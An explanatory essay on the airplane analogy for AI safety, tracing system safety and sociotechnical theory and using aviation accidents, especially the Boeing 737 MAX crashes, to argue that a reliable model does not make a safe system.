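# AI Safety as a Property of Sociotechnical Systems: The Airplane Analogy from Safety Engineering

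## The airplane example and where it comes from

System safety is the branch of engineering that finds and controls hazards across a whole system throughout its life, and it treats people, management and rules as parts of that system. Writers on artificial intelligence have used this approach to argue that a well-behaved AI model is not enough to make an AI system safe. The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, while the system also includes the software, people, organisations and rules through which that program works. An airplane illustrates the argument.

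An airliner with a perfect engine can still crash. Its wings, sensors and flight software also have to work, and work together. The pilots have to understand what the aircraft is doing, mechanics have to maintain it, and controllers have to keep other traffic out of its way. Someone also has to write the standards all these people follow and check that they follow them. An engineer who had tested the engine for ten years would therefore still know little about whether the flight would arrive safely.

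Such an arrangement is usually called a sociotechnical system, meaning that its behaviour depends on technology, people, organisations and rules working together. The engineering side of the idea developed from work on military aircraft and missiles, and the term came from research on coal mining.

### Missiles with no pilots to blame

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. The Air Force mostly blamed its pilots. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has written much of the history of what came next. As the field's leading advocate, she also uses it to draw a lesson. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), she writes that many flight engineers doubted that pilots were the only problem and wanted designers to build safety into an aircraft, as they do performance and structural strength. The Flight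 Safety Foundation, under Jerome Lederer, ran seminars on this idea, and at one of them in 1954 the aviation safety pioneer C. O. Miller gave a paper that may contain the first use of the term "system safety".

The Air Force did not take this very seriously until it began to build intercontinental missiles, which exploded often and carried no crew. On the early Atlas and Titan programmes, each designer and manager was responsible for the reliability of his own part, but no one was specifically assigned to make the whole system safe. Problems in the interfaces between parts therefore went unnoticed. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) reports that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within eighteen months of entering service.

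An Air Force manual that Leveson quotes in the white paper describes an accident in a missile silo. The elevator's designers had planned its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface and firing it. They had not considered that in a drill the crew would have to lower the missile with its fuel still on board. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. The missile then fell, widening the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. Launches also failed because of reversed gyroscopes, skipped steps, and managers who went ahead despite warnings because they were behind schedule.

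Correcting the deficiencies would have cost so much that the military retired the whole weapon and sped up work on its successor, Minuteman, the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The Air Force had published the first military specification for such programmes in 1962, and a general standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. The older approach, known as fly-fix-fly, was to wait for a crash, then find and correct the cause. Like Leveson, *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, says this approach was abandoned because nuclear weapons and spacecraft had to be safe the first time.

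NASA took up system safety after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. It hired Lederer, an engineer, who wrote the following year that system safety went well beyond hardware. He already counted social factors as part of it, including the motivation of designers, relations between staff and management, the interest of top executives, the effects of the legal system on accident investigations, politics and public sentiment.

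The airplane in the example is an airliner, and airliners got much of their safety from very reliable parts, which fits the analogy awkwardly. Leveson's white paper describes how commercial aviation engineers identify hazards, trace them to components, and give each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's failure rate. They also add redundancy and fix designs after crashes. Leveson thinks this approach works well because airliner designs change slowly, so old lessons stay useful, and because governments regulate the industry tightly. She reports, without giving figures, that when manufacturers introduced new features such as computerised cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes.

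### The word "sociotechnical"

Eric Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which studied groups and workplaces. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces the concept in its title to the institute's work in British coal mining in 1949. The government had just nationalised the industry. Productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

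One of the institute's trainees, Ken Bamforth, had been a miner. On a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, he found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had organised themselves in an unfamiliar way. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining gave each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors. On the Haighmoor, better control of the roof allowed shorter faces, and small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves, as miners had done before mechanisation. Absenteeism was low and output high. Trist concluded that researchers should study the machinery and the men together, and in 1950 he proposed treating workplaces as "socio-technical systems", whose results depend on how well the two fit together. *Socio Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, also traces the approach to the first mining study, which Trist and Bamforth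 published in 1951.

Trist set out to explain economic performance and job satisfaction, not safety, though he does mention that accidents on the Haighmoor were infrequent.

Leveson's work combines the two lines of thought. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes accidents as "complex processes involving the entire sociotechnical system". Her accident theory, STAMP, traces them to inadequately enforced limits on behaviour, at any level from the machine up to the regulator. The book's social ideas come mostly through engineers. Leveson quotes Lederer's list and the systems theorist Ralph Miles, who held that every technical system has a social system above it that supplies its purposes. She also builds on Jens Rasmussen, a European pioneer of safety research whose model of risk places government, regulators, company and management above the staff who do the work. Her clear shared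 influence with Trist is the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. Trist credits Bertalanffy's 1950 paper on open systems with shaping the mining research, and Leveson names him among the founders of systems theory.

Leveson has argued for joining the social and technical sides in several other works. Leveson and Dulac (2009) compare social science and engineering approaches to safety, and hold that organisational factors play a part in almost all accidents. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson proposes accident models that treat the social and the technical as one process. Leveson asks how to keep a combination of people and machines from killing someone or losing a spacecraft, whereas Trist wanted to know which combination works best.

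### What the terms mean

A *component* is one part of a system, such as an engine or an altitude sensor. Leveson also counts people, such as pilots, as components. A *specification* is a statement of what a component or system is supposed to do, and under what conditions. An engine's specification might set the thrust it must produce across a range of temperatures and altitudes. If the engine stops after taking in far more ice than the specification covers, it has not failed in the engineer's sense.

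Leveson defines an *accident* as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. Losses include property damage, pollution and failed missions as well as deaths and injuries, so a landing that wrecks the aircraft but hurts no one is an accident, as is a collision between two airliners.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with the worst surrounding conditions, will lead to an accident. In system safety, an aircraft flying too close to a mountain is a hazard. The mountain itself is part of the surroundings, although people in aviation often call it a hazard. Leveson also excludes states that a system has to be in to do its job. Two aircraft therefore create a hazard when they are closer together than the minimum separation, not merely by being in the air at the same time. The designer of an air traffic control system can influence that separation, but can't control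 the visibility or how alert the pilots are, which partly determine whether the aircraft collide.

An *emergent property* is a property of a whole that arises from how its parts interact and can't be determined from any part alone. Leveson's main example is safety. The same landing procedure may be safe for one aircraft or airport and dangerous for another. She calls statements about the safety of a single valve "meaningless" without information about where the valve is used. Reliability is different, on her account, because an engineer can measure it on the valve by itself.

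### The passage into AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied these ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter for a handbook on AI governance. He defines a sociotechnical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions taken together, and argues that design choices about the model alone cannot make such a system safe. He criticizes earlier "AI safety" research for focusing mostly on objectives, data and model classes, and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, as an example.

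The chapter's backbone is a list of seven lessons. They come from Leveson's 2011 book, where she sets seven old assumptions about safety against seven new ones, and Dobbe adds a reading of each for AI:

1. A reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, so look for hazards at the level of the system.
2. Accidents involve the whole sociotechnical system, so set limits on how its parts may behave and interact instead of hunting for a chain of causes.
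3. A low probability of failure guarantees nothing, so assume the model will fail and have a plan for when it does.
4. Operators' errors grow out of the conditions they work in, so bring the designers' understanding of the AI system into line with that of the people who use it.
5. Software can meet its requirements reliably and still be unsafe, so include it, and the organisations behind it, in the analysis of hazards.
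6. Systems drift towards higher risk, often under pressure to save money, so keep auditing, investigating and collecting reports.
7. Blame gets in the way of safety, so build an organisation in which people can report trouble and learn from it.

Dobbe illustrates the opening lesson with predictive policing. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a test for bias. But if the police who use it already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and the arrest records may then train the next model. The harm returns through this feedback loop, which a test of the outputs would not find because the loop runs outside the program.

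The airplane example comes from Dobbe's December 2022 summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He asks what keeps an airplane in the air, and his answer includes a well-designed plane, pilots, cabin and ground staff, maintenance, standards, audits, air traffic management, infrastructure and political agreements between countries. He complains that people tend to picture AI as a thing on its own. His worked example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where he sees failures of management and oversight behind the faulty technology.

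Dobbe's comparison starts with a good airplane and adds what lies outside it. Another version, of uncertain origin, starts with a perfect engine inside the plane. The difference matters because an engine can't carry anyone anywhere by itself, whereas a whole airplane is most of the way to being a working product, and its designers have already had to think about pilots, runways and weather. Anyone who uses the analogy has to decide whether an AI model is more like an engine or an airplane.

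### Three claims in one example

The airplane example easily supports the modest claim that a component working as specified is not enough to make a system safe. A single counterexample would establish this, and the silo elevator is close to one. The claim is also compatible with almost any view of what to do next. Someone could accept it and still work only on the engine, because they think a bad engine will bring the plane down whatever else goes right.

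A good engine may not be enough for a safe flight, but it does not follow that people can judge safety only for a whole system in use. An inspector who finds cracks in a turbine has learned something about safety without leaving the workshop. The stronger claim is supposed to rest on the idea of emergence, which supports it partly by definition, because if "safety" means freedom from losses in a particular setting, no one can assess it without the setting. Leveson's own examples are a little less strict than her principle. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she observes that an automatic door closing on a person is a hazard wherever the door is installed. Other hazards depend on the setting. People in a burning building need a door that opens on request, but on a moving train the same door could kill them. Inspecting a component alone can therefore reveal some dangers, so the argument for judging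 only whole systems has to be that the remaining dangers are too many or too serious to leave out.

The most ambitious claim is that effort and regulation should therefore shift from AI models to the systems and institutions around them. A person could believe this without believing that safety is emergent, but the usual argument relies on emergence. Defining safety as emergent isn't enough to support the claim, which also depends on where effort goes now, which part of the system is weakest, and what another year of work on each part would achieve. An airline whose engines fail on every tenth flight should fix its engines, even if safety is a property of the whole system. Dobbe's evidence on this point is his reading of the AI literature and policy proposals as of early 2022, from which he concludes that the lessons of system safety had "yet to be absorbed". This is evidence of where attention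 had gone, but it doesn't establish what the neglected work would achieve, and Dobbe himself warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer straightforwardly to AI.

One of the founding principles of system safety even counts against the shift. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the earliest stages of a project, and she argues that adding protective equipment to a finished design is usually more expensive and less effective than building safety in from the start. If the early decisions about an AI system include how to train the model, her principle is a reason to work on the model earlier and more intensively, while taking the rest of the system into account.

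## Why a perfect engine does not make a safe airplane

The claim that a component can work as specified inside an unsafe system depends on distinguishing reliability from safety. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something will do what its specification requires for a given time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents.

Engineers often express reliability as the average time between failures. Suppose an engine fails once every 100,000 hours on average (an invented figure) and is equally likely to fail in any hour. Its chance of running through a two-hour flight is then e^(−2/100,000), or about 99.998 per cent. This calculation does not take into account whether there is a mountain in the airplane's path.

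Aviation has had both accidents in which the component worked and component failures that did no harm. These cases test Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, though real flights are less clear-cut than the thought experiment.

### Four flights

| | Everyone lived | People died |
|---|---|---|
| Engines kept working | Lufthansa A320, Frankfurt to Barcelona, 14 September 1993: uneventful | Lufthansa 2904, the same aircraft later that day, Warsaw: 2 dead of 70 |
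| At least one engine lost thrust | US Airways 1549, New York, 2009: all 155 survived, 5 with serious injuries | United 232, Sioux City, Iowa, 1989: 111 dead of 296 |

The Lufthansa aircraft flew to Barcelona and back without incident, then left for Warsaw, where it ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation found in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) that the aircraft had been serviceable and that its engines were running at impact.

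The problem was in the braking system, although none of its parts had broken. An A320 slows down partly with spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and so put more weight on the wheels, and partly with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous if it opened in the air, so Airbus programmed the aircraft to keep them shut until sensors indicated that it was on the ground. The spoilers could open only if each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers could open only if both legs carried that load.

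Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew came in about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They banked to counter a crosswind and touched down on the right wheels alone. The left wheels touched down nine seconds later, after the aircraft had covered another 755 metres of wet runway without spoilers or reversers. The pilots could not override the lock. The investigators estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop.

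The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. They had landed with a tailwind well over the aircraft's limit, although a cockpit display showed it, and they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission treated the braking design as an influence on the crew's actions. If pilots count as components, as they do for Leveson, we can say that a component failed at Warsaw. But the engines did not fail, and the braking logic did what Airbus had specified.

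Leveson gives NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part failed. The spacecraft's legs normally gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had learned from their colleagues that such signals meant touchdown, so they wrote the software to shut off the descent engines in response. It did so, and the lander crashed.

US Airways 1549 lost thrust in both engines about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and its pilots landed it on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) found that each engine had run normally until it took in at least two Canada geese of about eight pounds each, one of which entered the core. The certification test at the time of the investigation called for a single 2.5-pound bird in the core.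 Industry and regulators told the board that an engine able to survive an eight-pound goose there would be too heavy and lose too much performance to be practical. Strictly speaking, the engines had not failed, because nobody had designed them for these conditions.

Everyone lived, partly because the crew flew well. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, which kept the aircraft's electrical power and stall protection working. The crew also followed the checklist for losing both engines, and so spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that could not be restarted. But the NTSB attributed most of the success to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". The water was calm, visibility was good, boats were nearby, and the aircraft happened to carry overwater equipment that the flight did not require.

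The ditching was also an accident by Leveson's definition, since it wrecked the aircraft and seriously injured five people. It shows that people can survive an engine failure, which is a weaker claim than that an unreliable system can be safe. A better example of an unreliable but safe system is a railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks. It may break every week and delay trains without hurting anyone, because its designers made it fail harmlessly.

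A fan disk burst in the tail engine of United 232, a three-engine DC-10. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in *McDonnell Douglas D-10* that the debris damaged all three hydraulic systems in the tail. Those systems powered the flight controls, so the pilots steered by varying the thrust of the remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. The NTSB (1990) traced the burst to a fatigue crack that inspectors at United's overhaul shop had missed, and blamed inspection procedures that made too little allowance for human limitations. A better engine would have saved the flight, but a better inspection routine or hydraulic lines that did not all run near the same engine would quite possibly have saved it too.

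Engines still matter. Almost every flight belongs in the top left-hand cell, and an airliner is in far more danger with its engines stopped than with them running. Saying that reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety leaves open how much it helps.

### What a perfect engine leaves behind

How much it helps depends on how many accidents the engine contributes to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has 100 accidents in 100 million flights, or one per million. Investigators file each accident under its main contributing cause:

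- crew decisions: 35
- equipment other than engines: 20
- engines: 15
- maintenance: 12
- weather: 10
- airports and air traffic control: 8

If no engine in the fleet ever failed, 85 of the 100 accidents would remain, and the rate would fall from 1 to 0.85 per million flights. More generally, if the accident rate is A and engines cause a share s of accidents, perfect engines leave a rate of A × (1 − s). If engines caused 90 of the 100 accidents, perfecting them would leave only 10. The arithmetic can therefore justify working on the component or on its surroundings, depending on s, which has to be measured.

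That number depends on how investigators classified the accidents, because most accidents have several causes and they had to pick one. United 232 could count as an engine accident or a maintenance accident. Suppose perfect maintenance would also have prevented 10 of the 15 engine accidents. Perfect maintenance would then prevent 22 accidents and perfect engines 15, but the two together would prevent 27, not 37. This overlap usually lets specialists claim that their own field could prevent a large share of accidents.

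### When small probabilities do not multiply

Airliners carry backups of essential systems, and the usual argument for backups is based on multiplying failure rates. Suppose each of three hydraulic systems fails on one flight in a thousand (again an invented figure). If the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one flight in a billion.

If a single event cuts all three lines on one flight in a million, the chance of losing all the hydraulics is roughly one in a million plus one in a billion, about a thousand times higher than the result of the multiplication. Making each system ten times more reliable would reduce the chance of three independent failures from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but the single event would still happen on one flight in a million. A fourth system routed through the same part of the aircraft would not help either.

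The burst fan on United 232 and the flock of geese over New York were both events of this kind. Safety engineers call the result a common cause failure. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, also describe common *mode* failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. They suggest the idea could help people judge how strong AI guardrails are, meaning the safeguards that developers put around a model. Two filters built on the same model might well let through the same harmful request, in which case the second adds little protection.

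The shared cause can also be a person's habit. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 that left Miami and nearly had to ditch in the sea after all three engines lost oil pressure. Mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to each engine without the O-rings that seal them. Spares can also lead people to take more risks. According to the paper, the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather rested partly on the belief that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed, but both failed.

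Multiplying failure probabilities is valid when the failures are independent. But it is hard to know whether they are, and testing each part separately can't establish it.

### How a stronger tank can be more dangerous

Greater reliability can even make a system less safe. Leveson's example is a pressurised tank. If engineers strengthen its walls, it will burst less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, a weak tank that bursts once in ten years and does $1 million of damage costs $100,000 a year on average, while a strong one that bursts once in forty years and does $10 million of damage costs $250,000 a year.

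Whether Leveson's warning applies depends on why the tank bursts. If rust eats through the wall at normal working pressure, a thicker wall delays the rupture without making it worse. The warning applies when the pressure rises until the tank bursts.

*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, retells the story with flammable gas and adds a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. With the valve, thinner and less reliable walls can be safe enough, but the designers still depend on the valve to open. Added protection can also cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

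### Hazards without failures

A system can be unsafe even when the whole system is reliable, not just a single component. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its chemicals very dependably while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood.

A critic could answer that if the plant's specification had prohibited toxic releases, the leaking plant would have counted as unreliable. That seems right. Leveson prefers to separate requirements, which come from a system's mission, from constraints on how people may pursue that mission, but one specification can contain both. If that specification were complete, a system that always met it would also be safe. The gap between reliability and safety therefore comes from what its writers left out or did not foresee.

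The car industry calls this gap "safety of the intended functionality" and has a standard for it, ISO 21448. McDermid and colleagues describe the question as whether a system is safe when it operates as intended. Traditional safety analysis looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption became harder to defend once manufacturers gave driving tasks to software, often with AI in it, because roads are complicated and designers can only partly predict the conditions on them. For example, an automatic braking system's camera and computer might both meet their specifications, yet the camera might be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low winter sun. Replacing parts wouldn't help, so the engineers would have to change the design or restrict where and when drivers can use the system.

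### Dobbe's two AI examples

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies both halves of Leveson's lesson to AI models. To show that reliability isn't sufficient, he points to facial recognition, which has become steadily more accurate. People with malicious intent can use it to marginalise particular individuals or groups, and greater accuracy makes it more effective for that purpose.

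Dobbe's facial recognition example is closer to the stronger tank than to the perfect engine, because the improvement itself adds to the harm. It also stretches the analogy, because the system's user intends the harm. Leveson's accidents are unplanned, and nobody at Warsaw wanted the aircraft to leave the runway. Dobbe's example belongs under safety only if safety includes protection from people who deliberately use a working system to hurt others, which in aviation is usually the job of security staff.

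Dobbe's example of unreliable but safe AI is weather prediction for aviation. The models are sometimes wrong, and their mistakes can be costly, but they rarely have to be dangerous because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. He adds the condition that the wider system must be properly designed. Lufthansa 2904 shows why he needs this condition. The tower's wind data were late, but the cockpit's wind display showed the tailwind and could have corrected them. The crew discussed the changing wind and still landed.

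### Is the claim trivial?

An aircraft engineer might find this obvious. Nobody in aviation thinks a good engine is enough to make an airplane safe, and regulators certify whole aircraft as well as engines. The airplane example is true but not very interesting if it only tells AI developers what every engineer already knows.

The difference between a reliable model and a safe system matters more if people in AI have been confusing the two. The most direct testimony that they have comes from *Safety*, which reports "immense interest in discussing model robustness as a safety strategy" across industry, government and academia, often with no broader thought about safety. A model is robust in this sense if small changes to an input, such as a slightly rotated stop sign, do not change its output. *Safety* classes this as a form of reliability. Its account of the interest in robustness is based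 on personal experience, though, and it names no projects and gives no count.

Dobbe argues that the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025, confuses safety with the reliability of a model's outputs. As evidence, he quotes its finding that "no current method can reliably prevent" even overtly unsafe behaviour by general-purpose models. That finding, which is only that the available methods are not good enough, doesn't quite support his claim. Someone could write it while believing that much better methods would still leave many safety problems.

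The glossary is better evidence for Dobbe, because it defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". But its examples, as he acknowledges, include use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, which depend on more than the model. The experts also recommend system safety methods that cover organisations and human factors, and they warn that tests miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe can fairly complain about proportion, since most of their discussion of remedies is technical and the executive summary does not mention system safety.

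The charge applies less well to the companies that build the most capable models. The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by early 2025 cover, among other things, the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that gave flawless instructions would be dangerous because it was so reliable. McDermid and colleagues therefore see these frameworks as a kind of "safety of the intended functionality". DeepMind's also includes measures beyond the model's behaviour, such as security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. McDermid and colleagues do find that the frameworks focus more on what the models can do than on where people will use them. They think this is unsurprising for a technology with so many possible uses.

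## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a test of the example

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Dobbe uses the two crashes as his worked example, and they are probably the closest real match to the airliner that crashes with a perfect engine. The engines worked on both flights and burned less fuel than the previous model's. But they were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the airplane handled, so Boeing added software to compensate. On both flights, that software pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

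The main source on the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) covers both crashes and gives more detail on events at Boeing and the FAA. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

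### Bigger engines and a software correction

The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Early in the design, Boeing's tests suggested that the new engines and their housings would make the controls too light as the airplane approached a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Certification rules do not allow controls that light near a stall, because a pilot could pull into one by accident.

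Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack (the wings' angle to the oncoming air) rose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to KNKT, Boeing also added MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

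The airplane had two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side, and two flight control computers. MCAS ran on one computer at a time and read only the sensor on that computer's side. It ran on the left computer for the first flight after the aircraft was powered up, then alternated between the two from flight to flight. Flight 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so MCAS was reading the left sensor, which was faulty. If MCAS had been running on the right computer, it would have read a working sensor and would not have activated.

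### The flight that landed

Warnings about speed and altitude had first appeared on the captain's display three days earlier. They kept coming back, so on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor. That fixed the original fault, but the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had rebuilt it the year before. KNKT thinks the shop most likely miscalibrated it, perhaps because a switch on the test instrument was in the wrong position. The shop had no written instructions for using that instrument.

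A test after installation should have caught the error. The engineer said the sensor had passed, but he did not record the values, and the photographs he gave investigators as evidence showed a different aircraft.

That evening another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations and 3 minutes 40 seconds, the crew flipped two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser, and they adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. The House committee credits a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit and recognised what was happening. KNKT adds that the captain had talked to the engineer before the flight and knew about the new sensor.

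The captain wrote up the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the two switches. He also filed a safety report, but nobody in Lion Air's safety department processed it that night because it was outside office hours. The crew of flight 610 therefore took over the aircraft without knowing how their colleagues had saved it.

These two flights come close to an experiment because the aircraft, sensor and software were the same on both, and the main difference was in the cockpit. Someone who examined only MCAS could have found it dangerous, but could not have predicted which flight would land safely.

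### How MCAS overcame the crew of flight 610

As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for most of the flight. The speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The one bad sensor caused all of this. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS for about two and a half minutes. They then retracted the flaps, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of doing so.

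From then on the same cycle repeated:

1. The sensor reported too high an angle, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees.
2. The captain used his electric trim switch, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
3. When he released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later it started again, because the sensor still read too high.

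A pilot could counter MCAS indefinitely by undoing each movement in full, but if the pilot undid only part of it, the stabiliser ended each cycle further nose-down. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations without correction were enough to reach the end of its travel. Under Boeing's original limit of 0.6 degrees per activation, it would have taken seven, but Boeing raised the limit in 2016 after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speeds.

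The pilots could have stopped the repetition by leaving the trim switch alone, because their own corrections reset MCAS. They could not have known this, since neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

According to the House committee, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Meanwhile the first officer spent over a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, while also answering an air traffic controller who gave the flight eight heading changes. The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The next MCAS activation lasted eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. By the end, after further activations, the force on the column had reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft was still descending.

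The crew was partly responsible for this. KNKT found that the two pilots had coordinated badly, and that the first officer's training records mentioned difficulty in handling the aircraft. But the airplane also made the problem hard to recognise. Pilots had learned a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, which moves continuously, but here it stopped whenever they trimmed. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any electric nose-down trim, but on the MAX Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it did not work on aircraft without an optional display. The House committee says that Boeing knew this and kept delivering those aircraft.

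Flight 302 had no known technical problems before departure. Its left sensor began giving false readings after a normal take-off, and four activations of MCAS were enough to bring it down.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In 2012 Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not. It rated the hazard "Major", meaning a significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in the crew's workload. The two more serious categories were "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic".

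The rating depended on pilots noticing the movement, pulling back on the column and then trimming away the remaining force. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would respond within three seconds. (The House committee gives four, probably including the one second that the guidance allows for noticing the problem.) On flight 610 the captain pulled back in less than two seconds, within the predicted time. But he did not use the trim switch until MCAS had been running for ten seconds, and the next time he took eight. KNKT explains that the crew were reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS.

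Boeing had a warning of this from its own simulator, where one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers. The House committee calls this inexcusable but concedes that no rule required Boeing to tell them.

The simulator tests behind the hazard rating also left out the other effects of a bad sensor. Engineers moved the stabiliser directly, so the test pilots had no shaking column or conflicting airspeed readings. This omission matters because the pilots were the backup for MCAS, and a single faulty sensor both set off MCAS and distracted them. That makes it a common cause failure, like the loss of both engines to geese over New York.

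Boeing's staff had also discussed repeated activations and decided they were no worse than a single one, because pilots would trim fully each time. When Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, it kept the rating. A Boeing document describes pilots reassessing the hazard in a simulator after this change, but KNKT concluded that the tests had never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees.

The rating determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. For a Hazardous or Catastrophic failure, engineers would have had to analyze what would happen if each part failed, and to work backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The less severe Major rating required neither. KNKT thinks the part-by-part analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Because Boeing based the Major rating on its assumptions about pilots, those assumptions let it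 skip work that might have shown they were wrong.

The rating also set the acceptable failure rate, and KNKT roughly checked whether the sensors met it. About 250 MAX aircraft had each flown some 2,000 hours, for a total of 500,000 hours. Each aircraft had two sensors, so this amounted to about a million hours of sensor use. One failure in a million hours was within the limit for a Major hazard, one in 100,000 hours, but exceeded the limit for a Hazardous one, one in ten million.

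But one failure is not much to calculate a rate from. KNKT also reports 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly caused by these sensors, in 240 million flight hours across the 737 fleet. That is one per 9.6 million hours, almost exactly at the stricter limit, and MCAS used only one of the two sensors at a time. An engineer with these figures might have argued that a single sensor was acceptable even for a Hazardous failure. The calculation also leaves out human error, although the safety case depended on the pilots.

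### Competition and delegated checks

The House committee grouped its findings about Boeing and the FAA under five themes:

1. *Production pressure.* Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, so it cut costs, held to its schedule and avoided slowing the production line.
2. *Faulty assumptions.* Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor, did not classify it as safety-critical, and expected pilots to cope with its malfunctions when most of them did not know it existed.
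3. *Concealment.* Boeing withheld information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, including the test pilot's result and the alert that did not work.
4. *Conflicts of interest.* Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA failed to pass on important information.
5. *Influence over the regulator.* FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

The conflict of interest came from delegation. US law lets the FAA delegate some of its checks because it can't do them all itself. Government auditors found in 2011 that delegates at one manufacturer had made about 90 per cent of the decisions on whether a new aircraft complied with the rules. Since 2009, Boeing had been choosing which of its own employees would do this work.

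According to the House committee, one of these employees agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer certification and extra training. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activations and faulty sensor data, both of which would contribute to the crashes, but he did not relay the concerns to the FAA.

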